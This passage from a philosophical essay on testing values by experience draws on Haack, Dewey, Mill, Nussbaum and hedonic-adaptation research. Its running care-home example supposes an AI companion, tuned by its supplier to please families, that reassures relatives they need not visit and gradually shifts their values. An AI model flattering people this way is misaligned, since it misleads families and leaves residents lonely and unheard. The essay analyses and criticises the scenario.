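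So the exchange does not fully explain how experience supports belief. But all three philosophers think experience does support it, and BonJour thought the opposite view led only to scepticism. The problem applies to every kind of observation. A manager who dismissed the mother's misery as evidence because it has no propositional content would also have to dismiss the nurse's sight of the empty chair.

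### Is it a third theory?

BonJour also wondered whether foundherentism is a kind of foundationalism, and Tramel (2008) argues that it is in *Haack's foundherentism is a foundationalism*. Haack holds that experience supports beliefs and needs no support from them. Every line of support therefore leads back to beliefs that get some support directly from experience. For Tramel, this makes the theory foundationalist, even if those beliefs also get support from other beliefs.

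Haack had already told BonJour that such a view makes no sense, because it requires setting aside a person's other beliefs when assessing a belief's initial support, then counting them as further support. She argued that nobody could believe there is a dog in the room without any other beliefs about dogs or about where they themselves were. Much of this dispute is about what the word "foundationalism" should cover. Both sides agree that experience must contribute some support and that other beliefs can add to it, which is all the care home example requires.

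### Tooley's objections

One of Tooley's objections concerns beliefs that are right by luck. Two slightly different shades of a colour can look identical, so someone who believes that two identical-looking shades are exactly the same is usually wrong. Tooley argues that in the rare case when the shades do match, Haack has to describe the person's experience as one of identical shades, and so has to count the belief as justified. Haack's discussion of day-old chicks suggests a reply. Normal observers cannot tell a chick's sex by looking, so the experience of looking at a female chick gives little support to the belief that it is female. Since they also cannot tell matching shades from nearly matching ones, the experience of looking at matching shades would give little support to the belief that they match.

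Another objection concerns beliefs about one's own experience. A person might have good evidence that a certain brain state always accompanies a certain experience, and that they are in that brain state. They could then be justified in believing that they are having the experience when they are not. Tooley finds this unacceptable and prefers a form of foundationalism in which only direct acquaintance with an experience can justify the belief that one is having it.

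Haack's theory does seem to have this consequence, but it is less strange for moods than for sharp pain. If a companion tells a resident every evening that she has had a happy day, the resident may have some reason to believe it even while she is miserable. Her misery is part of her evidence only if it affects what she believes. If it doesn't, Haack's best reply is that the resident's evidence is not comprehensive, since it leaves out how she feels.

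Tooley also asks whether the answers in a huge crossword could be justified if only one entry had a clue, and he finds nothing in Haack that settles this. Haack sets no minimum number of clues. But she doubts that anyone has beliefs without some experience behind them, because even faint memories of what a person has seen or read count. Real beliefs are therefore unlike the one-clue crossword, but counting such memories also admits many weak clues. A daughter who remembers reading a hundred cheerful welfare reports has a hundred experiences that count as support. Haack can discount them only by asking how good the daughter's reasons are for trusting the reports and what other evidence she lacks.

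Finally, Tooley objects that Haack has no principled reason for admitting perception, introspection and memory while excluding, for example, extrasensory perception. Haack replies that she is making explicit the standards people actually use, and extrasensory perception has no role in them. Tooley wants standards that would hold for any possible believer in any possible world. Haack offers none, but standards that suit human beings are enough for judging what goes on in a care home.

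### Evidence spread across a group

Haack also extended her theory to groups of scientists. A group's evidence consists of whatever its members agree on and, where they disagree, the statement that one or another of them is right. The members must also communicate well and have good reason to trust one another's reports.

One problem with this extension is that Haack makes an individual's justification depend only on that person's own experiences and reasons, although most of what scientists know depends on observations that others made. A physicist who has good reason to trust her textbooks and colleagues could meet Haack's conditions for individual justification even if nobody had made the measurements they report.

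The second problem is that a group can have decisive evidence that no one has put together. Suppose the night staff know only that the mother cries on Sundays, and the office staff know only that her daughter used to visit on Sundays. If both reasonably think their information isn't worth passing on, the home could meet Haack's conditions for believing that the mother is settling in, even though the two facts together undermine that belief.

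Contradictions pose a third problem. Haack excludes contradictory claims from a group's evidence because anything follows from a contradiction. But physicists have good reason to rely on both quantum mechanics and general relativity, which are incompatible. The crossword analogy fits this case better than the theory does, because a solver whose finished corners clash can still use both to judge the entries nearby.

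One response is to treat foundherentism as an account of when a belief is reasonable, given the evidence a person or group has, and not of when it is well enough grounded to be knowledge. The misled physicist and the poorly informed care home are then reasonable, though mistaken. Physicists can also reasonably use two incompatible theories, if Haack drops her rule about contradictions. But this makes the theory less useful as a check, because a daughter who trusts a hundred false reports may be entirely reasonable even though her mother is still lonely.

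### What is left of the clue

A crossword's setter fixes the answers, so a solver who misreads a clue is wrong about something already settled. Nobody decided in advance what the mother's crying shows. Whether it counts against the arrangement depends on how much loneliness matters compared with independence, and the staff's view about that is one of the values under test. They could agree that she is lonely but see that as an acceptable consequence of living her own life.

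A clue can count as evidence even if it needs interpretation. In Partisan Review, Haack argued that people with different background beliefs will disagree about what counts as evidence even if they share the same standards. A crossword solver who has wrongly written DOG will reject COT while following the ordinary rules, but can discover the mistake from other clues. If people must already know how much loneliness matters before they can treat any experience as evidence about it, they have no similar way to discover a mistake in their values.

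Two sets of values might fit everyone's experience equally well unless Boyd's view is right or suffering counts as evidence in its own right. On Boyd's view, facts about human needs would settle what is good for the mother, so there would be a right answer that nobody had set.

Even then, the crying is inferentially independent, because the staff did not infer it from their admiration for self-reliance.

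The crying also limits which interpretations the staff can defend. If they say her loneliness is an acceptable result of independence, they have to believe that she wants independence even if it makes her lonely. Other experiences bear on that belief, such as hearing what she says when asked, or watching her face when the doorbell rings. The staff can explain these away too, but each explanation is another belief that needs its own support. If its only support is the value they are trying to protect, it has no independent security. A critic can point this out without first deciding how much loneliness matters.

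The rival interpretations also lead to different predictions. If the mother is settling in, the crying should fade whether or not anyone visits. If she is lonely, it should ease in the weeks when her daughter comes. If she accepts loneliness to keep her independence, she should turn down at least some of the visits she is offered. The staff could learn a good deal by asking the daughter to offer a visit every Sunday for two months.

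## How does acting on a value test it?

Two months of Sunday visits would test a belief about what makes the mother cry. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people could test values in much the same way. During his lifetime the United States changed from a farming country into an industrial one, and he believed that many of its inherited moral rules no longer suited people's lives. He wanted a method for improving value judgements, not a supreme principle to replace those rules. His method was to act on the judgements and learn from the results. Eames (1961) points out in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* that Dewey regarded valuation as a special case of his general method of inquiry.

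### From a stomach ache to a prediction

Much of what people do is habit, which saves attention but can outlast the reasons for it. In Dewey's account, people start to reflect on a habit when something blocks it or its results disturb them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream without thinking about it. Dewey would call her liking a prizing, meaning that she cares about ice cream directly. A prizing shows mainly in behaviour, such as going back for a second cone, and requires no opinion about whether ice cream is worth it.

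Suppose a woman who enjoys ice cream starts getting stomach aches. At first she knows only that something is wrong. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) explains that Dewey called this an indeterminate situation rather than a problem, because people who have a problem already know what it is. Once she works out that she is lactose intolerant and that ice cream is the cause, she can ask whether she should keep eating it. Dewey called this appraising, or judging whether something deserves the care a person gives it.

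She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms or buy a lactose-free kind. She imagines living with each choice, including any side effects of the pills and the taste of the lactose-free kind. She chooses the lactose-free kind because it tastes just as good and pills would be a bother.

Dewey treats the woman's decision as a prediction that eating the lactose-free kind will have certain results and that she will value them. Anderson's rough version is "try it, you'll like it". Eating the ice cream tests both parts of the prediction. If the aches continue, she was wrong about the results. If they stop but she no longer looks forward to dessert, she was wrong about what she would value. If she was right about both, her original liking becomes a desire for a particular kind of ice cream, for reasons she can give. Dewey called such a desire a "union of prizing and appraising".

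Dewey made a similar distinction in *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929). To call something satisfying is to report how someone feels about it, while to call it satisfactory is to predict that it "will do", meaning that it will go on serving its purpose. Similarly, someone who calls a mushroom edible is predicting how it will affect people who eat it, not just reporting that someone has eaten it.

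The daughter finds it satisfying when the companion tells her she need not feel guilty. Whether her new visiting habits are satisfactory depends on what they do to her mother, and to her, over the next few years. Dewey thought satisfaction could even be a warning, because people who enjoy something tend to conclude that it deserves to be enjoyed.

### How a test can change the end

A common objection is that such experiments can test only means. Sunday visits might show how to reduce the mother's crying, but someone must already have decided that her crying matters. On this view, Dewey needs a final end that no experiment can supply.

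Dewey argued that people do not fully know what an end is until they know what it takes to reach it and what reaching it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a fall could injure her badly. A hungry-looking bear is on the other side. What she learns about the means changes her end, and she decides that she does not want to go to the lake after all.

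A critic could answer that she always cared more about her safety than about the lake, so no value changed. Dewey accepted that people always deliberate with some things they value and do not question at the time, but he denied that they have already fixed how much each one matters. For example, someone who usually buys cheap, durable suits may need a suit to interview for a much better paid job. He has to decide how much style matters this time, and he can't rely on his old priorities because he formed them for a different life.

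The care home could learn about its goal in the same way. Staff set out to make residents independent and assumed that fewer visits would help. If they find that residents with fewer visits also go out less and decide less for themselves, they may realise that they wanted residents to have control over their own days. Visits do not threaten that control, so staff would have both a more precise goal and a better way to reach it.

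In *Dewey's Theory of Values*, McDonald quotes Dewey's view that the care people devote to the means of reaching an end measures how much they value it, whatever they say about its importance. A care home that valued residents' independence would spend money on physiotherapy and a minibus into town. A home that cut visits and bought neither probably valued something else, such as fewer calls from residents.

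### Who decides whether the result is good?

The more serious difficulty is with the second part of the prediction, that people will value the results. Dewey tested this by seeing whether they do. But the families' values may have changed along with the companion's answers. If so, they may welcome the results for the same reason they welcomed the arrangement.

Dewey's standard of success makes this worse. He rejected any standard outside practice and held that a value judgement works if it solves the problem people face, as they describe it. The companion has solved the home's problem if that problem is residents ringing the bell too often, but perhaps not if it is their loneliness, since they may ring less and still be lonely. Staff who discuss residents with the companion every day may also adopt its description of the problem.

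Drift undermines the first part of the prediction less, because whether the mother cries on fewer nights when her daughter visits does not depend on how much anyone values her company. People whose values have drifted may not think to ask, or may not care about the answer, but if they check, they can find out that they were wrong.

Drift also makes failure more informative than success. Suppose families who have grown used to the companion would approve of the arrangement 99% of the time if it were good for residents and 90% of the time if it were bad. If good and bad were equally likely at the start, the families' approval would raise the probability that the arrangement is good to only 52%, while their disapproval would raise the probability that it is bad to 91%. This doesn't hold for families who dislike every change, since they would be just as likely to disapprove of a good arrangement.

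Dewey answered the worry about drift partly by arguing that people can appraise any prizing at another time, even if they have to take it for granted today. He also thought that they should appraise how a liking arose as well as what it leads to. The daughter can ask what made her comfortable with visiting less often. If she became comfortable because an assistant told her it was fine, after its supplier had adjusted it to please families like hers, she has a reason to think again. This works well when only one value has drifted. But she has to appraise each prizing against others, and if the assistant has influenced most of them, she could check them one at a time and find nothing wrong.

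Another reply is that failure can force people to describe their problem differently. When a treatment does not work, a doctor may reconsider the diagnosis. If residents ring less but have more falls, staff may have to accept that the bell was never the problem. But a new description can also excuse a failure. Staff who expected the mother to settle in within a month can decide that she needs a year. The doctor's new diagnosis is more than an excuse because it calls for a different treatment, which may also fail. The staff's new description would need to carry a similar risk of failure.

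Dewey's most useful reply is that a full test includes the effects on everyone. He identified three kinds of evidence about how to act: a person's own considered desires, other people's claims on that person, and other people's approval or disapproval. New regrets, complaints and disapproval all count against a principle. So a son who enjoys his free Sundays has not fully tested the arrangement until he knows how it affects his mother. This matters for drift because people burdened by an arrangement have less reason to grow comfortable with it than those who benefit.

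The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a Deweyan need not take every regret or complaint at face value. Some regrets only show the pull of an old habit, and some complaints are unreasonable, so people have to test regrets and complaints too. This is sensible, but it leaves staff free to dismiss every complaint as old habit.

The requirement to count everyone also comes from outside the test. A manager with no concern for residents could be satisfied with the arrangement. Dewey would have said that the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire, but that builds a moral commitment into the method. He also gave the manager a practical reason to listen: he thought people with power easily lose touch with what others need, and that this ignorance adds to the harm done by their selfishness. But the ignorance troubles only managers who want to know how residents are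 doing.

### Failing by one's own standards

John Stuart Mill's early life suggests that people can discover that a way of life has failed even if they already accept its values. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should be free to carry out experiments in living, so that practice could show the worth of different ways of life. In such an experiment, people live by a value or social arrangement and judge it by what follows. Anderson's article "John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living" (1991) treats Mill's own early life as one.

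John Stuart Mill's father raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. Mill expected to find his own happiness in working for reforms that would make everyone happier. In 1826, aged 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all those reforms came about at once, and realised he would not. He fell into a depression that lasted months. It began to lift when a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel moved him to tears, and Wordsworth's poetry later also helped.

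Anderson reads this as evidence against Bentham's theory. Living by the theory had not made Mill happy, and the theory could not explain what had gone wrong or why poetry helped. Mill's later view did better because it held that some pleasures are higher than others and that people need to cultivate their feelings.

Mill probably had unusually little independence from the values he was testing, because his father had controlled his education from early childhood. An upbringing based on Bentham's theory may have helped to cause his misery, but he did not infer that misery from the theory, and it did not depend on his opinion of Bentham. Still, the evidence comes from one life, with no one to compare it with. A loyal follower of Bentham could have blamed overwork, and Mill's recovery after reading poetry does not prove that poetry cured him.

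In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2018), the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi extends the idea of failure to whole ways of living together, such as the family or working life. Drawing on Dewey and Hegel, she treats them as attempts to solve problems. Each has its own standard of success and can fail to meet it. For example, a society may expect adults to earn their place in it through work and then leave many of them without work. Critics can show that something is wrong using the society's own standard, without needing one from outside.

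For Jaeggi, when people fail to live up to their principles, solving the problem may require changing the principles as well as the behavior. A society that ties people's standing to having a job, but has too few jobs, might create more jobs or stop tying standing to employment.

The care home promises independence. If a resident cannot reach the garden without help and can contact her family only through the companion, the home is failing by its own standard, whatever anyone thinks about loneliness. But if staff start calling residents "independent" because they make few requests, the home will seem to succeed even while residents lose control of their lives. Jaeggi can object that this change in meaning prevents the home from learning, because she also judges ways of life by how well they recognise and respond to their own failures. This lets her criticise people whose standards have drifted,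 but it relies on a value, openness to learning, that some traditional communities would rank below obedience.

### When the experiment changes the people

Mill's experiment changed what he valued, and experiments on a whole society can change what millions of people value. Fuerstein points out in *Democratic Experiments* that in several cases of moral progress in the United States, most people came to support a change only after it had happened. When the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v Board of Education* in 1954, opposition was massive and faded only over many years. Same-sex marriage likewise gained broad support only after a series of victories in courts and legislatures.

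Fuerstein explains this by the role of emotion in moral judgement. Laws and customs shape people's relationships, and through those relationships people learn, or fail to learn, to respond to what matters to others. Arguments alone may therefore not change their minds. Anderson's work on the abolition of slavery emphasises false predictions that emancipation exposed, such as the claim that freed people would work only to survive. For Fuerstein, acting on a moral belief can also improve the feelings with which people judge the outcome. Dewey had argued that someone who foresaw consequences but felt nothing about them would have no more reason to act than a "disembodied angel" doing mathematics.

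If Fuerstein is right, a care home's rule asking relatives to visit for one day a month might change their minds, even if most of them opposed it at first. They would eat lunch with residents and hear what the nights were like. After a year, some might care about things that welfare reports had never made them care about.

But the companion may have changed the relatives' feelings by a similar process, as they lived with the new arrangement, got used to it and came to approve of it. Approval after the event therefore cannot show whether people have learned or drifted. Fuerstein addresses this problem by setting conditions for a democratic experiment. It starts from some group's lasting dissatisfaction and tries to resolve it, and it takes place among citizens who are well informed and have fairly equal political rights, freedom to speak and a real part in public life. If residents had no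 say in whether the home got a companion and cannot get rid of it, their families' approval does not come from an experiment that meets these conditions.

New technology often changes people's values without anyone planning an experiment. Van de Poel and Kudina use Dewey's theory to explain how. In 2013, Google introduced Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and an internet connection. Google promised wearers control over their own data, a familiar idea of privacy. That control did not help the people around them, who could not tell whether a wearer in a cinema or a gym locker room was filming. Their unease led to new ideas of privacy, including the freedom to go unnoticed in public.

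van de Poel and Kudina call it value dynamism when people reinterpret a value for one situation, and value adaptation when the new interpretation spreads to others. For instance, the early internet encouraged the idea of keeping everything forever. Then old photographs began to cost people their jobs, and former prisoners found that a search for their name brought up their crime first. In 2014, European law recognised a "right to be forgotten", which van de Poel and Kudina class as value adaptation, although they concede that some countries already let people leave old convictions behind.

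They also describe value emergence, in which people form a value they did not have before. In their example, a society has no concept of justice, and whoever has food keeps it. Others grow angry, sharing turns out to prevent the anger, and in time people value sharing in general. The anger comes before the value and does not depend on it. If this is possible, people can sense that something is wrong without already having the right values, which supports Dewey's claim that experience can correct values from outside them.

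But van de Poel and Kudina also hold that people's values may change while they use them in an inquiry. When people decide that a problem is solved, they judge the situation and their values together. Bystanders' unease about Glass could have gone away because they gained protection or because they stopped expecting any. The DeepMind model has a similar weakness, since people's values can score better when the standard moves towards them.

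van de Poel and Kudina compare the way values justify choices in their account to coherentism, because values connect a new judgement with earlier judgements and with those of other people. Their theory explains how values change, but it does not show that a given change is an improvement. The paper *Understanding value change* treats normative accounts of such change as relatively independent of descriptive ones.

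### What a usable test needs

Given these difficulties, a test that can catch drift seems to need four things: a prediction made beforehand, a comparison, a way to reverse the change, and a result that the people affected by it can see. The Sunday visits show what each would involve.

Before the visits start, the night nurse and the rest of the staff should write down their rival predictions about the mother's crying and what they will do in each case, such as making the visits regular if they help. Otherwise staff could see the crying ease and then decide that it had never mattered much. Staff can still change their minds, but the written record lets others see that they have and ask why.

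If the daughter visited every Sunday, the only comparison would be with earlier months, and her mother might have improved anyway. A better test would be to draw lots for which four of the next eight Sundays she visits. Suppose the mother cries on four of the eight nights, exactly the four without a visit. If visits made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four Sundays from eight. The trial would not show whether the mother missed her daughter or would have welcomed anyone. Having volunteers visit on some of the other Sundays could help settle that.

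Comparison matters for testing values as well as for identifying causes. Dewey noted that nobody knows the results of trials nobody has made, so an arrangement that works may still be much worse than an untried one. Families who have only lived with the companion cannot say from experience whether they would prefer to live without it.

The Sunday trial is easy to reverse, but two years with the companion are harder. By then, relatives have filled their weekends with other things, and the home may have cut the staff who used to sit with residents. The people judging the arrangement have changed too. Alternating short trials lets people judge each way of living while they still remember the other. Some choices, such as selling a parent's house to pay for care, can't be tested this way, but a family can at least try the part they doubt most first, perhaps with a month's stay before the sale.

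The woman with the stomach ache had an easy test because she both chose the ice cream and felt the ache, presumably within hours. In the care home, the daughter chooses how often to visit, but her mother bears most of the result. The mother may not know there was a choice. If she thinks her daughter has lost interest, she may blame her daughter, or herself, and never complain about the arrangement. Before the first Sunday, staff should tell the mother what the home changed and why, and ask what she would count as an improvement. She also needs a way to see the trial's results and respond in her own words, without the companion summarising them.

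## What can suffering and satisfaction show, given that people adapt?

Suppose the mother does respond, and says that Sundays without a visit are miserable. Most people would conclude, without consulting a theory of ethics, that those Sundays are bad for her. Some philosophers think this reasoning is right, because anyone who feels pain can tell directly that it is bad. If so, a resident's misery is evidence against the care home's outlook even if everyone there, including the resident, took their other values from the companion.

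But after two years of seeing little of her daughter, the mother may say she is fine either because she is content or because she has stopped hoping for anything else.

### Can people feel that pain is bad?

Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, defends the view that pleasure is the only thing with positive moral value. He argues from phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience to find out what it is like. His argument has three premises:

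1. The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection is reliable when it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already true.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, and he means the same argument to cover the badness of displeasure.

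The definition of reliability is the least controversial part. If 954 of every 1,000 beliefs that a process produces are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of them should give it a 95.4% chance of being true. It is harder to decide what counts as one process. Introspection might be right 95% of the time about whether a sound is loud and much less often about whether a feeling is good. Sinhababu compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. People could check the telescope on distant things on Earth, which gave them reason to trust it about Jupiter's moons. Likewise, he thinks, introspection gets ordinary facts about experience right, so people can trust it about the goodness of pleasure. This comparison works only if the goodness of a feeling is the same sort of feature as the loudness of a sound.

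Few people doubt that introspection can detect strong feelings. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu points out that even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, accepts that people can tell when they are in serious pain. But false expectations or extreme emotion can mislead them. Introspection is also much worse at identifying what caused a feeling, so the mother can know that she is miserable and be wrong about why.

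In a 2022 essay, Joe Carlsmith argues against inferring a feeling's value from how it feels. Even if people have direct access to their pleasures, and all pleasures share one distinctive feeling, he argues that this gives them only one more fact about what the world contains. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, could agree about exactly how a toothache feels and still deny that anyone has a reason to stop it. Feeling a toothache doesn't help anyone detect badness if badness is something beyond the natural world, and if it is part of the natural world, someone still has to work out which part the word "bad" refers to.

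In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Sharon Hewitt (2008) tries to close this gap by explaining where the concept of badness comes from. She argues that all negative experiences share a felt quality that nobody can describe accurately without calling it bad, and that people acquired their concept of intrinsic badness by feeling that quality. On her view, a nihilist who understands how toothache feels should already admit that it is bad.

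One objection is that pain is bad only because people react against it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser can make pain less horrible, although the sensations stay the same. Some patients given morphine say they still feel the pain but no longer care about it. Hewitt concludes that pain normally combines a sensation, such as burning or stabbing, with a feeling of badness, and that morphine takes away the feeling of badness. The philosopher Richard Hall thinks morphine takes away only a reaction, so pain was never bad in itself. On either view the patient is better off no longer minding, so a nurse can give the morphine without deciding between them.

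The care home also needs only a weaker principle than the one these philosophers want to prove, namely that suffering is bad for the person who suffers unless something makes up for it. This principle is a value judgement, so experience doesn't test values entirely on its own. But people who defend the visiting arrangement accept the principle as readily as people who attack it, and neither group learned it from the companion.

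### Is anything else reliable?

Sinhababu's conclusion that pleasure is the *only* good thing depends on rejecting every other source of moral belief. His main evidence is disagreement. At the end of the *Odyssey*, for example, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats their deaths as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu argues that whenever people disagree about a moral fact, somebody is mistaken. Widespread disagreement therefore means widespread error, which shows that people's usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable.

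He extends the argument to beliefs that people share. Every culture may teach that adults should provide for their elderly parents, but parents strongly influence what children learn about morality, which would explain the agreement whether or not the belief is true. On this account, the daughter's sense that she owes her mother something has no authority apart from the pleasure and pain at stake.

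This goes too far. Disagreement shows that many moral beliefs are false, but some ways of forming them may still be much better than others. Judgements people make calmly and with good information could be more reliable than average, as Rawls hoped. Sinhababu would ask for independent evidence that they are. But people also disagree about pleasure, and some think sexual pleasure is bad. Sinhababu attributes their belief to guilt or disgust rather than introspection. He may be right, but a defender of calm reflection could explain away disagreement in the same way.

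Sinhababu also observes that people adjust their beliefs about the facts to fit their values. For example, people who feel justified in eating meat easily believe that animals don't suffer much. Staff who feel justified in discouraging visits may just as easily believe that residents aren't lonely, so their impression of how residents feel is less reliable than asking the residents themselves.

### The judgement inside a pleasure

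According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought that an adult's pleasures already contain judgements about whatever the person is enjoying, so he would have objected to treating them as raw data. When the companion tells the daughter that she need not feel guilty, the daughter's relief includes the belief that her mother is all right. If that belief is false, her relief is no evidence that the visits were unnecessary. Dewey added that good and bad people take pleasure in different things, so people can ask whether they should want to be someone who enjoys a particular thing.

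Sinhababu can accept most of this. On his account, introspection reveals only how good the relief feels, and someone has to find out about the mother in another way. Dewey regarded pleasure as a sign of the good, and he trusted a desire more when the person had thought about where acting on it would lead. Someone can therefore easily test the daughter's relief by telling her that her mother cries at night and seeing whether any of the relief remains.

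### Harm, cost and injustice

If the mother is miserable on Sundays, the Sundays are bad for her. They may still be worthwhile, because pain can lead to something better. Physiotherapy after a hip operation hurts, but it helps people walk. In 80,000 Hours' *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, Rawlette gives the example of a painful break-up. The pain reflects how much people need close relationships, but the couple may still have been right to part.

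Pain doesn't show injustice either. Imagine two residents of a care home who are equally unhappy because they get no letters. One woman's daughter has died, and the home has been losing the other woman's post. Only the second woman has a complaint against the home. Sinhababu agrees that introspection alone produces no beliefs about which actions are right.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad, but that women who depend on men have to put up with it. She later left, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. The abuse hurt her both before and after she changed her mind, but she came to see it as an injustice because she now believed that she had rights and that her husband was violating them.

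People can also lose something important without feeling worse. Carlsmith imagines Phoebe, a physicist who has firmly refused to enter a machine that would give her pleasant illusions. A neighbour who believes that only pleasure matters drugs her and puts her in it anyway. She feels better than before, but the people around her are simulated and she is mistaken about physics. Carlsmith thinks the obvious wrong is that the neighbour overrode her will.

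A listener put a similar case to Rawlette, in which someone secretly replaces a person's spouse with a robot that makes the person just as happy. She wasn't sure this would be terrible, but she named the value of truly caring for another person as her strongest reason to doubt her own theory. A mother's cheerfulness during her afternoons with the companion is good evidence that she enjoys them, but it can't show whether she would have chosen them over her daughter's company, or whether anyone gave her the choice.

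### Is suffering easier to recognise than flourishing?

Someone might hope to avoid these difficulties by looking only for suffering. Judging whether a person is flourishing, or living well as a whole, requires a view of what makes a life good. A monk and a politician will have different views, and Dewey thought there could no more be one best way of life than one ideal house for all times and places. But the monk and the politician can still agree that toothache is bad. Vasanti also still felt pain when she believed she had to accept it.

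Some of this may also apply to loneliness. Rawlette cites work by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp showing that physical pain and intense sadness share some brain pathways. Opioids that relieve pain also reduce animals' distress at being separated from their group. This suggests that the misery of separation doesn't depend entirely on what a culture teaches about being alone, though overlapping brain activity can't show that physical pain and sadness feel alike.

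But suffering may also depend on interpretation. Nussbaum opens her chapter with a passage from Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife" (1914). The narrator recalls a doctor who was upset by the filthy women's quarters where she lived and assumed the women were in constant pain. She says he was wrong, because people who think little of themselves don't see neglect as unjust and so don't suffer from it. The letter is fiction, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that real people respond this way. Similarly, a resident could find an empty Sunday lonely if they expect a visit and restful if they don't. Some parts of flourishing are easy to observe, though. Staff don't have to settle what a good life is to find out whether a resident eats enough and can reach the garden.

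Suffering from a broken hip depends much less on interpretation than suffering from humiliation does, and loneliness probably falls somewhere between them. Flourishing varies in the same way. When people who were taught to accept their situation still find it painful, their suffering is evidence against what they were taught, but an observer can learn much less from the absence of suffering.

A survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, shows that a lack of complaints can be weak evidence of good health. Pomona College class notes quote Nussbaum's account of the results, which she took from the economist Amartya Sen. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Suppose, for illustration, that half the widows were ill and only ill widows complained.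 A widow who didn't complain would still have about a 49% chance of being ill, compared with 50% before the survey.

The class notes warn against taking the survey at face value, because the women may have had other priorities. The women may also have distrusted the interviewers or expected less of their bodies. A woman who feels ill but won't say so needs a safer way to speak, while one who thinks constant exhaustion is normal may need to learn that it isn't.

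### When people want less because they can get less

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to restricted or harmful conditions. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the idea well known through the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, the fox changes its preference unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what it can't have. Elster's account concerns only how the preference arose, not whether the fox would be better off with grapes.

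Sen was more concerned with how adaptation affects measures of welfare. Deprived people may reduce their desires to what seems feasible, so that someone who has gone hungry for years can be pleased with a small meal. A government that asks only whether such people are satisfied may overlook them.

In a 2001 article with the same title as her chapter, Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and she proposes a list of central capabilities that everyone should have. The list helps separate harmful adaptation from the ordinary kind, such as giving up on becoming a concert pianist. But the people who write the list could be mistaken, or their values could have drifted too. In the care home, staff who had come to admire self-reliance might put "managing alone" at the top.

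Another danger is treating deprived people as if they didn't know their own minds. Serene Khader accepts that bad circumstances can deform what people want, but denies that this shows they lack autonomy. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes her worry that seeing the problem as a lack of autonomy would encourage people simply to abandon their existing values. She wants outsiders to look for improvements that fit those values. The reviewer thinks she is too wary of cultural criticism that is painful but reasonable.

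Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that the standard examples involve deformed preferences. A woman who puts up with dirty water because she has never had any other kind hasn't chosen it over clean water. She may be choosing sensibly from bad options, or may not know what else is possible. If Baber is right, better options and information would reveal what such women already wanted.

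These accounts lead to different readings of the mother's remark, "I don't need visits." She may have given up hope, like the fox, or she may be sparing her daughter the drive, or she may have enjoyed quiet weekends for seventy years. If critics could call her preference adaptive just because she disagreed with them, they could dismiss her testimony whenever it was inconvenient. Staff could instead ask what she would like if the drive were short and her daughter had plenty of time.

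### Getting used to it

People's feelings adapt, as their preferences do. Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return towards its earlier level after circumstances change. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paralysed group averaged 2.96.

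The paralysed group in this study was clearly less happy than the comparison group, and the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't observe adaptation happening. The study therefore doesn't prove that everybody recovers from everything, though people often cite it as proof. Richard Lucas (2007) had better data, from German and British surveys of the same people year after year. In the German survey, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before and seven years after a long-term disability began. Across the two surveys, life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little.

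If happiness does recover, that is good news, and the higher rating is accurate. A resident who has stopped minding the noise of the lift is better off than one who lies awake listening to it. But a rating depends on what the person takes the numbers to mean as well as on how they feel, and staff may mistake a change in how someone uses the scale for recovery. After a terrible winter, the mother may rate an ordinary lonely day in March as 8 out of 10 because she now compares it with January.

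The 1978 study contains a hint of this. The paralysed group rated their happiness before the accident at 4.41, while the comparison group rated their own past happiness at only 3.32. The past probably looked better to the accident victims once they had lost it, which could also have made the present look worse. They may instead have been unusually happy people before the accident.

Researchers can check how people use a scale by asking them to rate invented characters as well as themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) did this when they asked people how much say they had in government. Respondents in China reported having more say than respondents in Mexico did. But about 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an invented person who suffered in silence, and after the researchers adjusted for differences in how people used the scale, the Mexican respondents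 had the higher ratings. The care home could describe a woman who spends each Sunday alone and crying, then ask residents to rate her week. If the mother gives that woman 7 out of 10, her own 8 is little evidence that her week was good.

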